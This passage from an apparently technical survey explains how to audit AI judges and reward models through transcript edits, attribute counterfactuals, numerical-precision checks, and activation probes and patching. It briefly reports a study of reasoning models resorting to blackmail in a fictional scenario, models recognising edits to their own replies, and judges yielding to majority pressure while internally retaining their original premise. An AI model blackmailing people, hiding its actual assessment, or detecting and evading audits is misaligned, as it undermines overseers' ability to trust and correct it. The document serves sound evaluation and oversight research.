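How much credit an agent gets also depends on how the auditor changes it. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compared several ways to measure how much each agent in a group contributes. Removing agents usually gave most of the credit to a few of them, while replacing their models or improving their prompts spread it more evenly. Asking a language model to predict the effect of removing an agent used fewer resources than actually removing it, but generally overestimated how well the rest of the group would do. An audit report should therefore state exactly what the auditor removed and what, if anything,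 replaced it.

### When the altered transcript looks unnatural

A model may react to an edit because the edit looks out of place. Macar and colleagues studied this with reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a model can resort to blackmail. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences they wrote or took from other contexts had little effect, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. If an auditor inserts a handwritten doubt into a judge's reasoning and the verdict stays the same, doubt may still have mattered.

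Natural variation between samples can sometimes replace editing. In the same study, Qwen3-8B read résumés and decided whether to invite the candidate to an interview, which is close to a grading task. Macar and colleagues sampled 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé, grouped similar sentences and measured how the chance of an invitation changed after each kind of sentence. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified lowered the chance. Mentions of skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, often lowered it too.

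Some models can recognise edits to their own earlier replies. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted opinions on everyday choices that contradicted a model's usual preferences. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions and never rejected text it had written. It also often returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign. One replay program added hidden formatting tags to the messages it reloaded, and removing the tags changed how often models disowned the text. An auditor should therefore compare the raw restored prompt with the original before changing anything.

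### What closed models allow

The available tests depend on how much access the provider gives.

| Test | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Delete, replace or relabel a message | Ability to send a new prompt |
| Measure the margin directly | Probabilities of the possible verdicts |
| Cut off the reasoning and force an answer | Access to the reasoning and control over the start of the reply |
| Block attention | The model's weights and code |

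An auditor who doesn't have the judge's probabilities can estimate the margin from repeated runs. If the judge chooses B in 75 of 100 runs and A in 25, the estimate is log(75/25), or about 1.10. This fails when all the runs agree, because the estimate is then infinite.

An open model can also help decide which tests to run on a closed one. Chidichimo used Llama-3.3-70B to find the messages that had led other models to give a false answer about someone's travel plans, then used the providers' services to test the original models without those messages. Removing them all cut the share of false answers from 58% to 2%, while removing only the most important one cut it to 50%. Testing the original models was essential because the false answer could have had different causes in the open model.

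## How can a changed reward-model score be explained?

A scalar reward model does not sample, so with fixed weights it gives the same input the same score, apart from small numerical effects. If its ranking of two answers changes, the input, the weights or the processing of the scores must have changed. A generative reward model samples its text, so an auditor has to treat it like any other judge.

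### How large are the numerical effects?

Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026), in *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, ran the same reward model in two software systems and compared its scores for identical inputs. The largest difference was 0.0000057 on a CPU and 0.0042 on a GPU. Scoring eight texts at once instead of one did not change the scores on the CPU and changed them by at most 0.0016 on the GPU.

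An auditor can use such figures to work out which preferences numerical effects could reverse. The preference margin is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. If each score can move by up to 0.0042, the margin can move by up to 0.0084, so numerical effects can reverse a preference only if its margin is smaller than 0.0084.

These tests used 32-bit numbers, and the effects can be much larger at lower precision. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, studied text classifiers, which, like reward models, score a text in a single pass. Changing the batch size changed no labels at 32 bits. In a 16-bit format, it moved predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points, although labels changed mostly in near-ties.

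Padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long, can change a model's input even when the text stays the same. In classifiers built on GPT-2, changing the amount of padding changed about one label in five. The software counted each word's position from the start of the padding, so more padding gave every word a new position. Numbering only the real words removed the effect. Kasa and colleagues trained these small classifiers from scratch, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reward models. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that moving the padding from right to left shifted one large reward model's average score by only about 0.0005.

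### When the software changes the score afterwards

Training software often adjusts a reward model's raw scores before using them. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes subtracting a constant from the scores so that those of the reference answers average zero. Because every score shifts by the same amount, the model's preferences between answers stay the same.

A length penalty can reverse preferences. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. Suppose answer A scores 0.8 points higher than answer B but is 50 tokens longer. With the smaller penalty, A loses 2 points relative to B and ends up 1.2 points behind. If the system saved both raw and adjusted scores, an auditor can detect the reversal without running the model again.

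### Splitting a change between the input and the model

Often the input and the weights both change between rounds. Perhaps a developer revised the instructions that accompany each answer and also retrained the reward model. To separate the two effects, the auditor needs the old weights and has to score both inputs with both versions. In this invented example, the figures are margins in favour of answer A:

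| | Old input | New input |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| New model | +0.1 | −0.4 |

The margin fell by 1.2 in total, from +0.8 to −0.4. Write m(model, input) for the margin. Adding and subtracting the margin of the old model on the new input splits the total into two parts:

m(new, new) − m(old, old) = [m(old, new) − m(old, old)] + [m(new, new) − m(old, new)]

The first bracket is the effect of the input, 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The second is the effect of the model, −0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9. The auditor could equally well change the model first, which would make the model's effect 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 and the input's effect −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5.

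Both calculations are correct. They differ by 0.2 because the new input lowers the margin more under the new model than under the old one. Averaging the two orders gives the Shapley values for the two causes, −0.4 for the input and −0.8 for the model. The average is convenient, but it doesn't show that neither change alone would have reversed the preference, so an audit report should include all four margins.

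The split also depends on the scale of the scores, because one version may produce larger margins than another. Doubling the new model's margins in the example to +0.2 and −0.8 would lower the share of the total change attributed to the new model from 67% to 59%, even though it would rank the answers the same way. An auditor can reduce this problem by dividing each version's margins by their typical spread on a fixed set of answer pairs.

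During training, the reward model's input changes because the model being trained writes new answers in each round. Pan and colleagues point out that these answers move further from the examples the reward model learned from. Even small rewordings can change a score considerably. The average score may therefore rise because of the new answers alone, even if the reward model's weights are frozen. Scoring a saved set of old answers with each version of the reward model shows how much changes to its weights contributed.

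### Testing one attribute at a time

If the weights caused the change, the auditor still has to find out what the new version rewards differently. The auditor can do this with attribute tests, which involve editing an answer and scoring it again. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without bullet points is not enough, because the answers with bullet points may also be longer or more accurate.

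Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, developed an early version of this method:

1. Take two answers to the same prompt, one of which scores higher.
2. Ask a language model to find the words that matter for one attribute, such as clarity or harmlessness.
3. Ask it to rewrite the text around those words, so that the higher-scoring answer becomes worse on that attribute or the lower-scoring one becomes better.
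4. Score the new text and see whether the preference reverses.

A rewrite that reverses the preference is called a counterfactual, and one that does not is a semifactual. The researchers tested rewrites for 15 attributes and calculated how often each attribute reversed the preference. That rate depends on the original margin as well as the attribute. A 0.5 drop in the preferred response's score reverses a margin of 0.3 but not one of 0.8, so the auditor should also record how far the score moved.

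### Why RATE rewrites an answer twice

A language model that edits one attribute often changes others too. While making a review sound more positive, it may also correct typing errors, and those corrections may change the reward model's score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the language model rewrite each answer twice.

Write R(y) for the score of answer y, and Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) for rewrites of y with and without the attribute. The estimated effect of the attribute on one answer is

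R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if y lacks it

RATE averages these differences over all the answers. If an answer has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. The calculation does not use the original answer's score.

Suppose the attribute adds t points to the score, the unintended corrections add a points, and the rest of the answer is worth s. The original then scores s + t, the first rewrite s + a, and the second rewrite s + t + a. Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the original's gives t − a, which mixes the two effects, but subtracting it from the second rewrite's score gives t because a cancels.

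The researchers tested this on film reviews, adding typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should have almost no effect on the score. One review with errors scored −7.6. Its first rewrite began with a consonant, had no errors, and scored −5.6. The second rewrite began with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Over the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more errors, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong.

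The cancellation relies on two assumptions. The unintended changes must be the same on average in both directions, and their effect on the score must not depend on the attribute. The first assumption would fail if the editing model added headings when it made an answer more helpful but left them in place when it made the answer less helpful.

On real reward models, simple comparisons of average scores gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE's corrected estimates did. Reber and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent preference for long answers comes from how people measured it.

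### Training a model to explain the scores

Both methods test only attributes that a researcher has thought of. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to propose its own hypotheses about what a reward model rewards. Each hypothesis describes one behaviour that a small edit could add or remove, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".

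The explainer was trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate hypotheses that GPT-4o had written for 4,825 pairs of answers. It then proposed several hypotheses for each of another 4,000 pairs, and a different language model edited the answers to test them against the reward model's scores. If a hypothesis was right, adding the behaviour it named to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's score, and removing the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. Hypotheses that passed both tests became positive examples for the second stage, and an equal number of failed ones became negative examples.

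In one example, a user asked for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The reward model scored two wrong answers: 24 with a worked solution, which got 4.81, and 4 with no steps, which got 2.39. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.31, and removing them from the long answer lowered its score by 3.59. The worked solution therefore probably helped cause the preference for the long answer, but it doesn't justify that preference because its steps are wrong.

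The researchers evaluated the method on 300 new pairs, with three hypotheses per pair. The table shows the share of hypotheses that passed both tests for each of three reward models. The ranges cover explainers built on three language models.

| Source of the hypotheses | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
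| Explainer after the first stage | 32–33% | 25–28% | 36–40% |
| Explainer after both stages | 44–48% | 38–41% | 43–45% |

Learning from the test results raised the pass rate by 5 to 16 percentage points. The final explainers also did better than GPT-4o, which had written their first training examples. For one combination of explainer and reward model, the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. The advantage over GPT-4o averaged 6.3 points and was statistically significant in every run.

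Still, more than half of the final hypotheses failed at least one test. Many of these accurately described how the answers differed. When a language model was given only the hypothesis and the two answers, it identified the higher-scoring answer 82% to 92% of the time. A hypothesis can therefore predict a preference without being correct about its cause, so an auditor should run the edits for the disputed item rather than accept the explainer's output.

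The pass mark is also lenient, because any change in the expected direction counts, however small. Requiring both tests still gives some protection against editing artefacts. If the editing model tends to improve every text it touches, additions will pass too easily but removals will tend to fail.

He and colleagues also looked for patterns across many pairs. RM-Mistral tended to favour direct answers and clear steps, but also friendly remarks and stated confidence levels. They then picked out behaviours that seemed unrelated to quality, added them to rejected answers, and retrained the reward model on the altered examples. RM-Mistral's score on a test of resistance to such behaviours rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining it on the same amount of ordinary data raised the score to 76.2%, so the targeted examples added only 2.5 points more than ordinary data did.

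### Running the same tests on two versions

To explain a change between training rounds, an auditor can run the same attribute tests on both versions of the reward model. Both versions should score exactly the same edited texts, because new edits would add another difference. Suppose the old model in the earlier example gave answer A a margin of 0.8 and the new model gave it 0.1, on the same input. A contains bullet points, so the auditor removes them and scores the pair again:

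| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with A as written | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Margin with A's bullet points removed | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Effect of the bullet points | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

The new model gives bullet points much less weight, which accounts for 0.5 of the 0.7 fall. The other 0.2 must come from something else. A double rewrite is still needed even when the same edits are used for both versions. If the edit also corrected a typing error, the effect of that correction cancels out between the versions only if both give it equal weight.

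Few published studies compare versions in this way. In the clearest case, Jiang and colleagues tested two versions of a reward model with the same architecture but different training data. For each version, they ranked the 15 attributes by how often worsening an attribute reversed the model's preference. The correlation between the two rankings (1 would mean they were identical) was 0.60 and 0.71 on two datasets but only 0.16 on a third, which concerned harmful requests. On that third dataset, the second version was most sensitive to attributes such as harmlessness and whether the answer avoided the question. Only the second version had trained on this dataset, so the tests pointed to a difference the researchers already knew about.

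The same study shows that a preference can stay the same while its basis changes. Both versions gave the higher score to an answer that refused to reveal who owned a phone number. Making that answer less appropriate or less assertive reversed the first version's preference, while only edits to sensitivity and informativeness reversed the second's. The researchers conclude that the second version had better grounds for its preference. But a larger original margin between the scores would also make a preference harder to reverse, so the size of each score change matters here too.

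Reber and colleagues compared FsfairX with an NCSOFT model that was meant to correct several of FsfairX's biases, including a preference for long answers. Measured with RATE, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

Other studies measured how preferences change with the weights, without editing answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on two base models, Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. They saved a version every 1,000 steps and used each one to score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version more strongly favoured words about achievement and freedom, while the Gemma version more strongly favoured words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed early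 in training, then levelled off without closing. Between the first and last saved versions, the Gemma model's scores rose for words like "choice" and fell for words like "neighbors".

This method avoids editing artefacts because single words need no rewriting, but it provides little evidence about how the models score long answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used full answers and found that reward models slightly favour the outputs of their own base model. Rebuilding a reward model on a new base could therefore change its preferences even if the preference data stayed the same.

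*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) compared reward models trained on ordinary data with models trained on data containing an artificial pattern of sycophantic phrasing. When trained on the altered data, the paper's own design lost an average of 1.7 points of accuracy on familiar kinds of data and 1.1 points on unfamiliar ones.

None of these studies starts with a recorded reversal and estimates how much of it is due to the input, the weights and particular attributes. The individual steps have some support, but the full procedure seems untested on a real case.

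### When an edit changes too much, or nothing useful

Even an edit that looks small rarely changes just one thing. One of He and colleagues' examples tested the hypothesis that the reward model favours answers that open with a direct reply. The user had asked why cattle can fly, and adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the weaker answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. But that answer had contained a confused remark about cattle having wings, so the new sentence also made it more clearly correct. Deleting the direct reply from the stronger answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75, but the same edit also deleted a closing offer of further help.

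Automatic checks can catch some of these problems. *DynaCF* (2026) rejects an edited answer if it shares too few words with the original or, for some kinds of task, if the numbers have changed. Its limits are stricter for mathematics and code, where a small edit can make a correct answer wrong. These checks would not have caught the deleted offer of help, so an auditor still has to read the edited answers.

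Some pairs have no usable counterfactual. Jiang and colleagues looked for edits to each answer that would reverse the preference. They found at least one such edit for each answer in 80% of comparisons from a dataset about helpfulness and 69% of those about harmful requests, but in only 33% of those from HelpSteer2, which has much longer answers. A pair without a reversal can still be informative, because the edits show how much each attribute moves the score.

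The problem is worse when no valid edit exists. A one-word answer has no structure to remove, and nobody can make a proof incorrect without changing its content. *DynaCF* treats a pair with no valid edit as insensitive to the attribute. This is a reasonable default for deciding how much weight each training example gets, but an auditor should record such pairs as untested. Leaving them out could bias the results, since long or technical answers are probably the hardest to edit.

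Average effects can also hide effects on individual answers. If bullet points raise the scores of half the answers by one point and lower the rest by one point, their average effect is zero, although they change every score. RATE can report separate averages for answers that have an attribute and answers that lack it, and these can differ considerably. Neither average explains a particular reversal, so the auditor has to edit the two answers involved, preferably several times, because a language model may produce a different edit each time.

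A correction can nearly remove length bias across a whole dataset but leave reward models biased between answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction for length bias to five reward models. Across all answers in one dataset, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the old one. On mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction. An auditor should measure a reward model's preferences between answers to the same prompt, because that is mainly where they matter.

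Correcting one attribute can also shift the problem to another, which a test of the corrected attribute alone would miss. When the researchers trained a chatbot with the length penalty, its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, and its stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Without the penalty, neither measure got worse during training.

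The researchers also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can always show whether a bias has disappeared or moved elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on which answers the trained model writes. An auditor comparing two versions of a reward model should therefore repeat the attribute tests on answers from models trained with each version. A substitute that takes less compute is to have one model write many answers to each prompt and test the ones that each version scores highest.

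## What do a judge's internal activations reveal?

Replays and attribute tests change an evaluator's input and measure its output. If the evaluator's weights are available, an auditor can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a verdict. These might show, for example, whether a judge still registers a bug that it has stopped reporting.

### Probes, lenses and patching

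At each token position, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds its own results to it. For layer ℓ, the update is

x(ℓ + 1) = x(ℓ) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

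A probe is a small classifier trained on saved activations. Most probes are logistic regressions of the form p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the list of activations at one layer, and w and b are learned during training. For example, an auditor could train a probe to predict from a judge's activations which of two answers people prefer.

A lens translates a middle layer's activations into words and needs no labelled examples. The simplest kind, the logit lens, applies the model's final conversion step directly to the middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This often gives nonsense in earlier layers, which encode information differently. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the difference. It measures how small changes at a given layer affect the model's final state, averages this over 1,000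 prompts, and uses the average to translate the activations. The output is a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read faulty code, the lens showed that the model had registered the bug. The method is approximate, and its basic form covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

Patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another, whereas attention blocking cuts information off. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) illustrates patching with a multiple-choice question about Kant. A model answers D on its own but A after reading three other models' arguments for A. The researchers copy the activations at one layer from the first run into the second. If D becomes likely again, the other models' influence had already reached that layer.

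Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, measure the effect of a patch as

share restored = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

Suppose a judge rates a summary 4, but only 2 after someone inserts an error. If patching activations from the first run into the second raises the second rating to 3.5, the patch restores (3.5 − 2) / (4 − 2), or 75% of the difference. A related method, steering, adds a chosen pattern to the activations instead of copying them from another run.

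### Decodable, influential or used

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The table applies them to answer length.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Length is decodable | A probe can tell which answer is longer | Whether length has any effect on the verdict |
| Length information can influence the verdict | Changing that part of the activations changes the verdict | Whether it had this effect in the original run |
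| The judge used length | The information, at its natural strength, helped produce this verdict | Whether length was a good reason |

Auditors usually want to establish the third claim, which is the hardest. A strong intervention can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself, so its success does not show how the judge normally decides.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate the second claim in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They added irrelevant notes to answers, such as a statement that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. In three open judges, they found the activation pattern that accompanied lower scores. Adding this pattern to ordinary inputs reproduced the biased scores, and subtracting it from biased inputs restored the original scores. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. They conclude that the pattern is enough to control the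 score, but they don't claim that it is how the judge normally arrives at a biased score.

### What probes found behind wrong verdicts

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is the worse one. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel position bias. The verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, although the same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on easier pairs. Probes trained on the judges' activations matched the labels 84.6% of the time without any change to the judges.

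The probes might have learned surface patterns in the benchmark, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. To test this, the researchers removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probes. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Much of the original advantage therefore came from these features, and some of the rest could come from surface features that the researchers did not measure.

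The prompt contains both answers, so some information about their quality must enter the network. The result shows that a simple classifier trained on human labels can extract this information from the activations. The judges had no such labels and may never have combined the information in that way, so the result does not mean that they had reached the right verdict and then withheld it.

### When the advantage disappears

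The advantage was much smaller on most other benchmarks. The next table gives results for a simpler probe that uses only the lens output at each layer, so its LLMBar figure is below 84.6%. The first column of figures shows how well answer length alone predicts the human label.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, averaged over both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 84.0% |
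| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 75.8% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 73.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 56.3% |

The better length alone predicted a benchmark's labels, the more the probe improved on the ordinary verdict, with a correlation of 0.90 across all eight benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using probes when length alone predicts at least about 75% of the labels, but this threshold comes from only those eight benchmarks. The probes also had no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, where there was no second answer to compare for length.

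Probes are therefore of limited use to an auditor. A probe may help if a judge seems to be following surface features, but averaging the verdicts over both orders works just as well on many ordinary comparisons. Probes also transferred poorly to benchmarks outside their training data, so the auditor would need human labels for items similar to the disputed ones.

### Where the verdict forms

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran each comparison again with the answers swapped to find out where verdicts form. A judge that prefers the same answer both times gives the verdict A in one run and B in the other. The researchers copied activations between these runs at ten depths and recorded the earliest depth at which most verdicts changed.

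The patch took effect at a median of 58% of the way through the network, whereas a lens could first read the final verdict at about 91%. In a model with 32 layers, those depths are roughly layers 19 and 29. The patch took effect at an earlier layer than the lens could read the verdict in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. A middle layer can apparently hold what decides the verdict in a form that later layers can use but a lens can't read. The verdict may therefore be largely settled even if a lens finds no trace of it.

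These depths are approximate because they come from only 8 to 12 pairs per judge. A patch copies everything at that position, so it can show that a layer holds information that decides the verdict, but not what that information is. A patch in a late layer is almost guaranteed to work because the copied activations already contain the other verdict, so the useful finding is how early a patch can work.

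Vasava and Jiang found a similar sequence in two judges that rate summaries. They inserted a specific error, such as a wrong name, and kept only the cases where the rating changed. In one judge, Themis, information about the error reached the final position around layers 13 to 15 of 32, and the rating became readable at layer 26. This is close to an audit of a changed score, but the researchers already knew the cause because they had inserted the error.

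The output format can also change a verdict late in the network. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rated two matching sentences 3 out of 5 for similarity but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers copied activations from a run that gave the top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would otherwise have produced a negative verdict. This reversed at least 99% of verdicts on four of five tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, but at most 25% on any task in Llama-3.1-8B.

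Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the models form a shared evaluation, which different output stages then convert into a score or a label. This fits the Qwen result well, but the failures in other models could also mean that those models store the evaluation differently for each format. Either way, an auditor should check whether both rounds used the same output format before looking for a change in the evaluation.

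### Why attribution scores can mislead

Patching every part of a network takes many runs, so researchers often use direct logit attribution, which requires less computation. It calculates how much each component adds directly to the score of the final verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a correlation of only 0.31 between these figures and the effect of disabling components. Attribution was highest around layer 30, but disabling components had the largest effect around layer 18.

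Direct attribution misses indirect effects, which made up 82% of the total in the experiments. For example, an early component might mark which answer came first, and a later one might turn that mark into a preference. The method would attribute the bias to the later component, even though disabling the early one would also remove it.

Attribution can also look more accurate than it is. In an earlier test on reward models, attribution had a correlation of about 0.97 with causal effects, but a check with random components showed that this was an artefact, and the corrected correlation was 0.32.

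Disabling components gave clearer results. Turning off a small set of attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text, reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing the pattern associated with length eliminated the preference for longer answers but did not improve agreement with human labels. Removing the cause of a bias therefore does not always make a judge more accurate.

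### Choosing where to read

If a judge writes a rationale first, the activations just before the verdict may come too late to show how it decided. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that the written reasoning already contains the conclusion by then, and the verdict only copies it. Even if an alternative verdict has almost no probability at that point, the judge may have considered it earlier.

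Forcing a verdict before the judge writes anything causes a different problem by making the verdict more sensitive to the order of the answers. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) read a verdict from the first token on 924 pairs where the judge would have started its reply with something else. Swapping the answers reversed 89.7% of these forced verdicts, compared with 47.5% of the verdicts that the judges gave after writing their reply. Most of the forced verdicts therefore reflected the order of the answers. An auditor who forces verdicts during a replay should first check that they usually match the ones the judge would have written.

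Activations can help predict which verdicts are unstable. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) trained probes on four small judges to predict whether swapping the order of two answers would change the verdict. On JudgeBench, the probes gave a pair that flipped a higher risk score than one that did not 62% to 85% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. This was 6 to 11 percentage points better than a predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, verdict probabilities and first choice with the answer lengths. The probes also worked on MT-Bench without retraining.

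This is a real grading task, and the probes use only the first run. But the second run was a swapped comparison, not a new round with objections or votes. The researchers state that their results show prediction rather than causal use. An auditor could use a high risk score to choose which items to rerun, but not to explain why a verdict changed.

### Models that gave in to a majority

Experiments with group pressure are closer to a debate judge's situation, but they use factual questions. Kumarappan and Mujoo gave Llama-3.1-8B 400 humanities questions that it could answer correctly, each with arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. It switched to the wrong answer 76% of the time.

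Copying activations from the run without arguments into the run with them had no effect at layers 10 to 12, but restored 38% of the lost probability of the right answer at layer 14, 87% at layer 16 and about 97% from layer 18 onwards. The other models therefore influenced the answer mainly between layers 14 and 18. A probe for the right answer fell to 19% accuracy at the last layer, below the chance level of 25%, so the activations there indicated the wrong answer rather than just becoming unclear. Because the probe read the last layer, this result adds little to what the model's answer already showed.

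Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, asked whether something else from the original answer survives in the activations. They first tried to read out the answer itself, a multiple-choice letter. When a model had given in, its original letter ranked first only about 6% of the time, which could suggest that the models had really been persuaded.

But the method failed a positive control, a test on cases where the right result is known. A coordinator told the model which letter to report regardless of its own answer, so the reported and original letters differed by design. The method ranked the original letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Because it missed this known difference, the 6% figure is not evidence for or against persuasion.

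The researchers then looked for an unstated premise instead. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to identify Spain before it can answer Madrid. Nobody mentions Spain in the conversation. After the model answers, three scripted participants all say the capital is Rome, and the model answers again. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that switches to Rome still represents Spain.

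Ni and Zou applied the Jacobian lens just before the model gave its second answer. They measured how often the original premise was among the lens's top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated premise. A reading of 0 means no sign of the original premise, and the maximum is 1. They fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before running its main test. The table shows the readings for models that gave in, first with their earlier answer visible and then with it hidden.

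| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Premise reading | Gave in, answer hidden | Premise reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Three of the four models still clearly represented the premise when their earlier answer was visible. The reading for the fourth, Llama, was statistically above zero but negligible. All four represented the premise when the answer was hidden, so they could not simply have been inferring it from their earlier answer.

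The size of these readings and the comparison between lenses both depend on the threshold. If only the top 10 tokens count, the reading with the answer visible falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other three models. The logit lens rarely placed the premise in the top 100, but without a cutoff it also ranked the premise above the control. The evidence that some trace of the premise remained is therefore stronger than the evidence that only the Jacobian lens can find it.

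### Does the remaining premise matter?

To test whether the premise could still affect the answer, Ni and Zou pushed the models' activations towards the premise. The original answer then became the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed towards an unrelated premise. The push worked in at most 4% of cases in Gemma, no better than a push towards the unrelated premise, and never in Llama.

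Pushing directly towards the original answer worked in 66% to 98% of cases across the four models, so the failures do not mean that the method was broken. But the experiment was exploratory, and the researchers chose the strongest-performing push after seeing the results. The margins of error for the two premises also touched in the larger Qwen model. The premise was about as readable in Gemma's activations as in that model's, so being able to read information in the activations did not predict whether pushing towards it would change the answer.

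A low reading is also hard to interpret. In another control, a coordinator told the models to give a particular answer regardless of their own view. The premise reading fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0.00 and 0.04 for the others. A model that only has to repeat an answer may not work out its own, so a low reading cannot show that it has abandoned the premise. Llama's results in unscripted debates support this caution. Its reading was 0.20 in the 29 cases where it gave up a right answer for another participant's wrong one.

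A high reading does not prove that a model holds a belief either. On questions about birthplaces and universities, three of the four models also represented a premise behind the majority's answer when they switched to that answer, such as a city in the country the majority had named. Questions about capitals did not provide this evidence, because three models never switched on them and the fourth showed no clear sign of the majority's premise when it did. The models still represented the original premise in a version where they had not answered before seeing the others' answers, so they may work it out from the question rather than retain it from an earlier answer. Ni and Zou therefore describe the premise as represented rather than believed.

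### Applying this to a changed verdict

Suppose a judge rejects a program because of a bug in the blind round, then accepts it after seeing the other judges' votes, as happened in Shu's experiment. With an open judge, an auditor could check whether the activations still show the bug when the judge accepts the program:

1. Save the activations at the same position in the blind round, a second look and the debate round.
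2. Train a probe on other programs with and without similar bugs, and confirm that it detects this one in the blind round.
3. Run it on a corrected version of the program with the same votes, to check that it isn't responding to the votes themselves.
4. Tell the judge to accept the faulty program regardless of its own view, to see whether the probe can still detect the bug when the stated verdict is false.

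If the probe still detects the bug after the judge changes its stated verdict, the judge still represents its original objection, which counts against the explanation that it stopped registering the bug. The judge may now give the bug less weight, however, so this doesn't show that it still classifies the program as faulty internally. Showing that the votes caused the switch would still require replays without them. If the probe no longer detects the bug, that is only weak evidence that the judge stopped registering it, unless the probe passed the last control.

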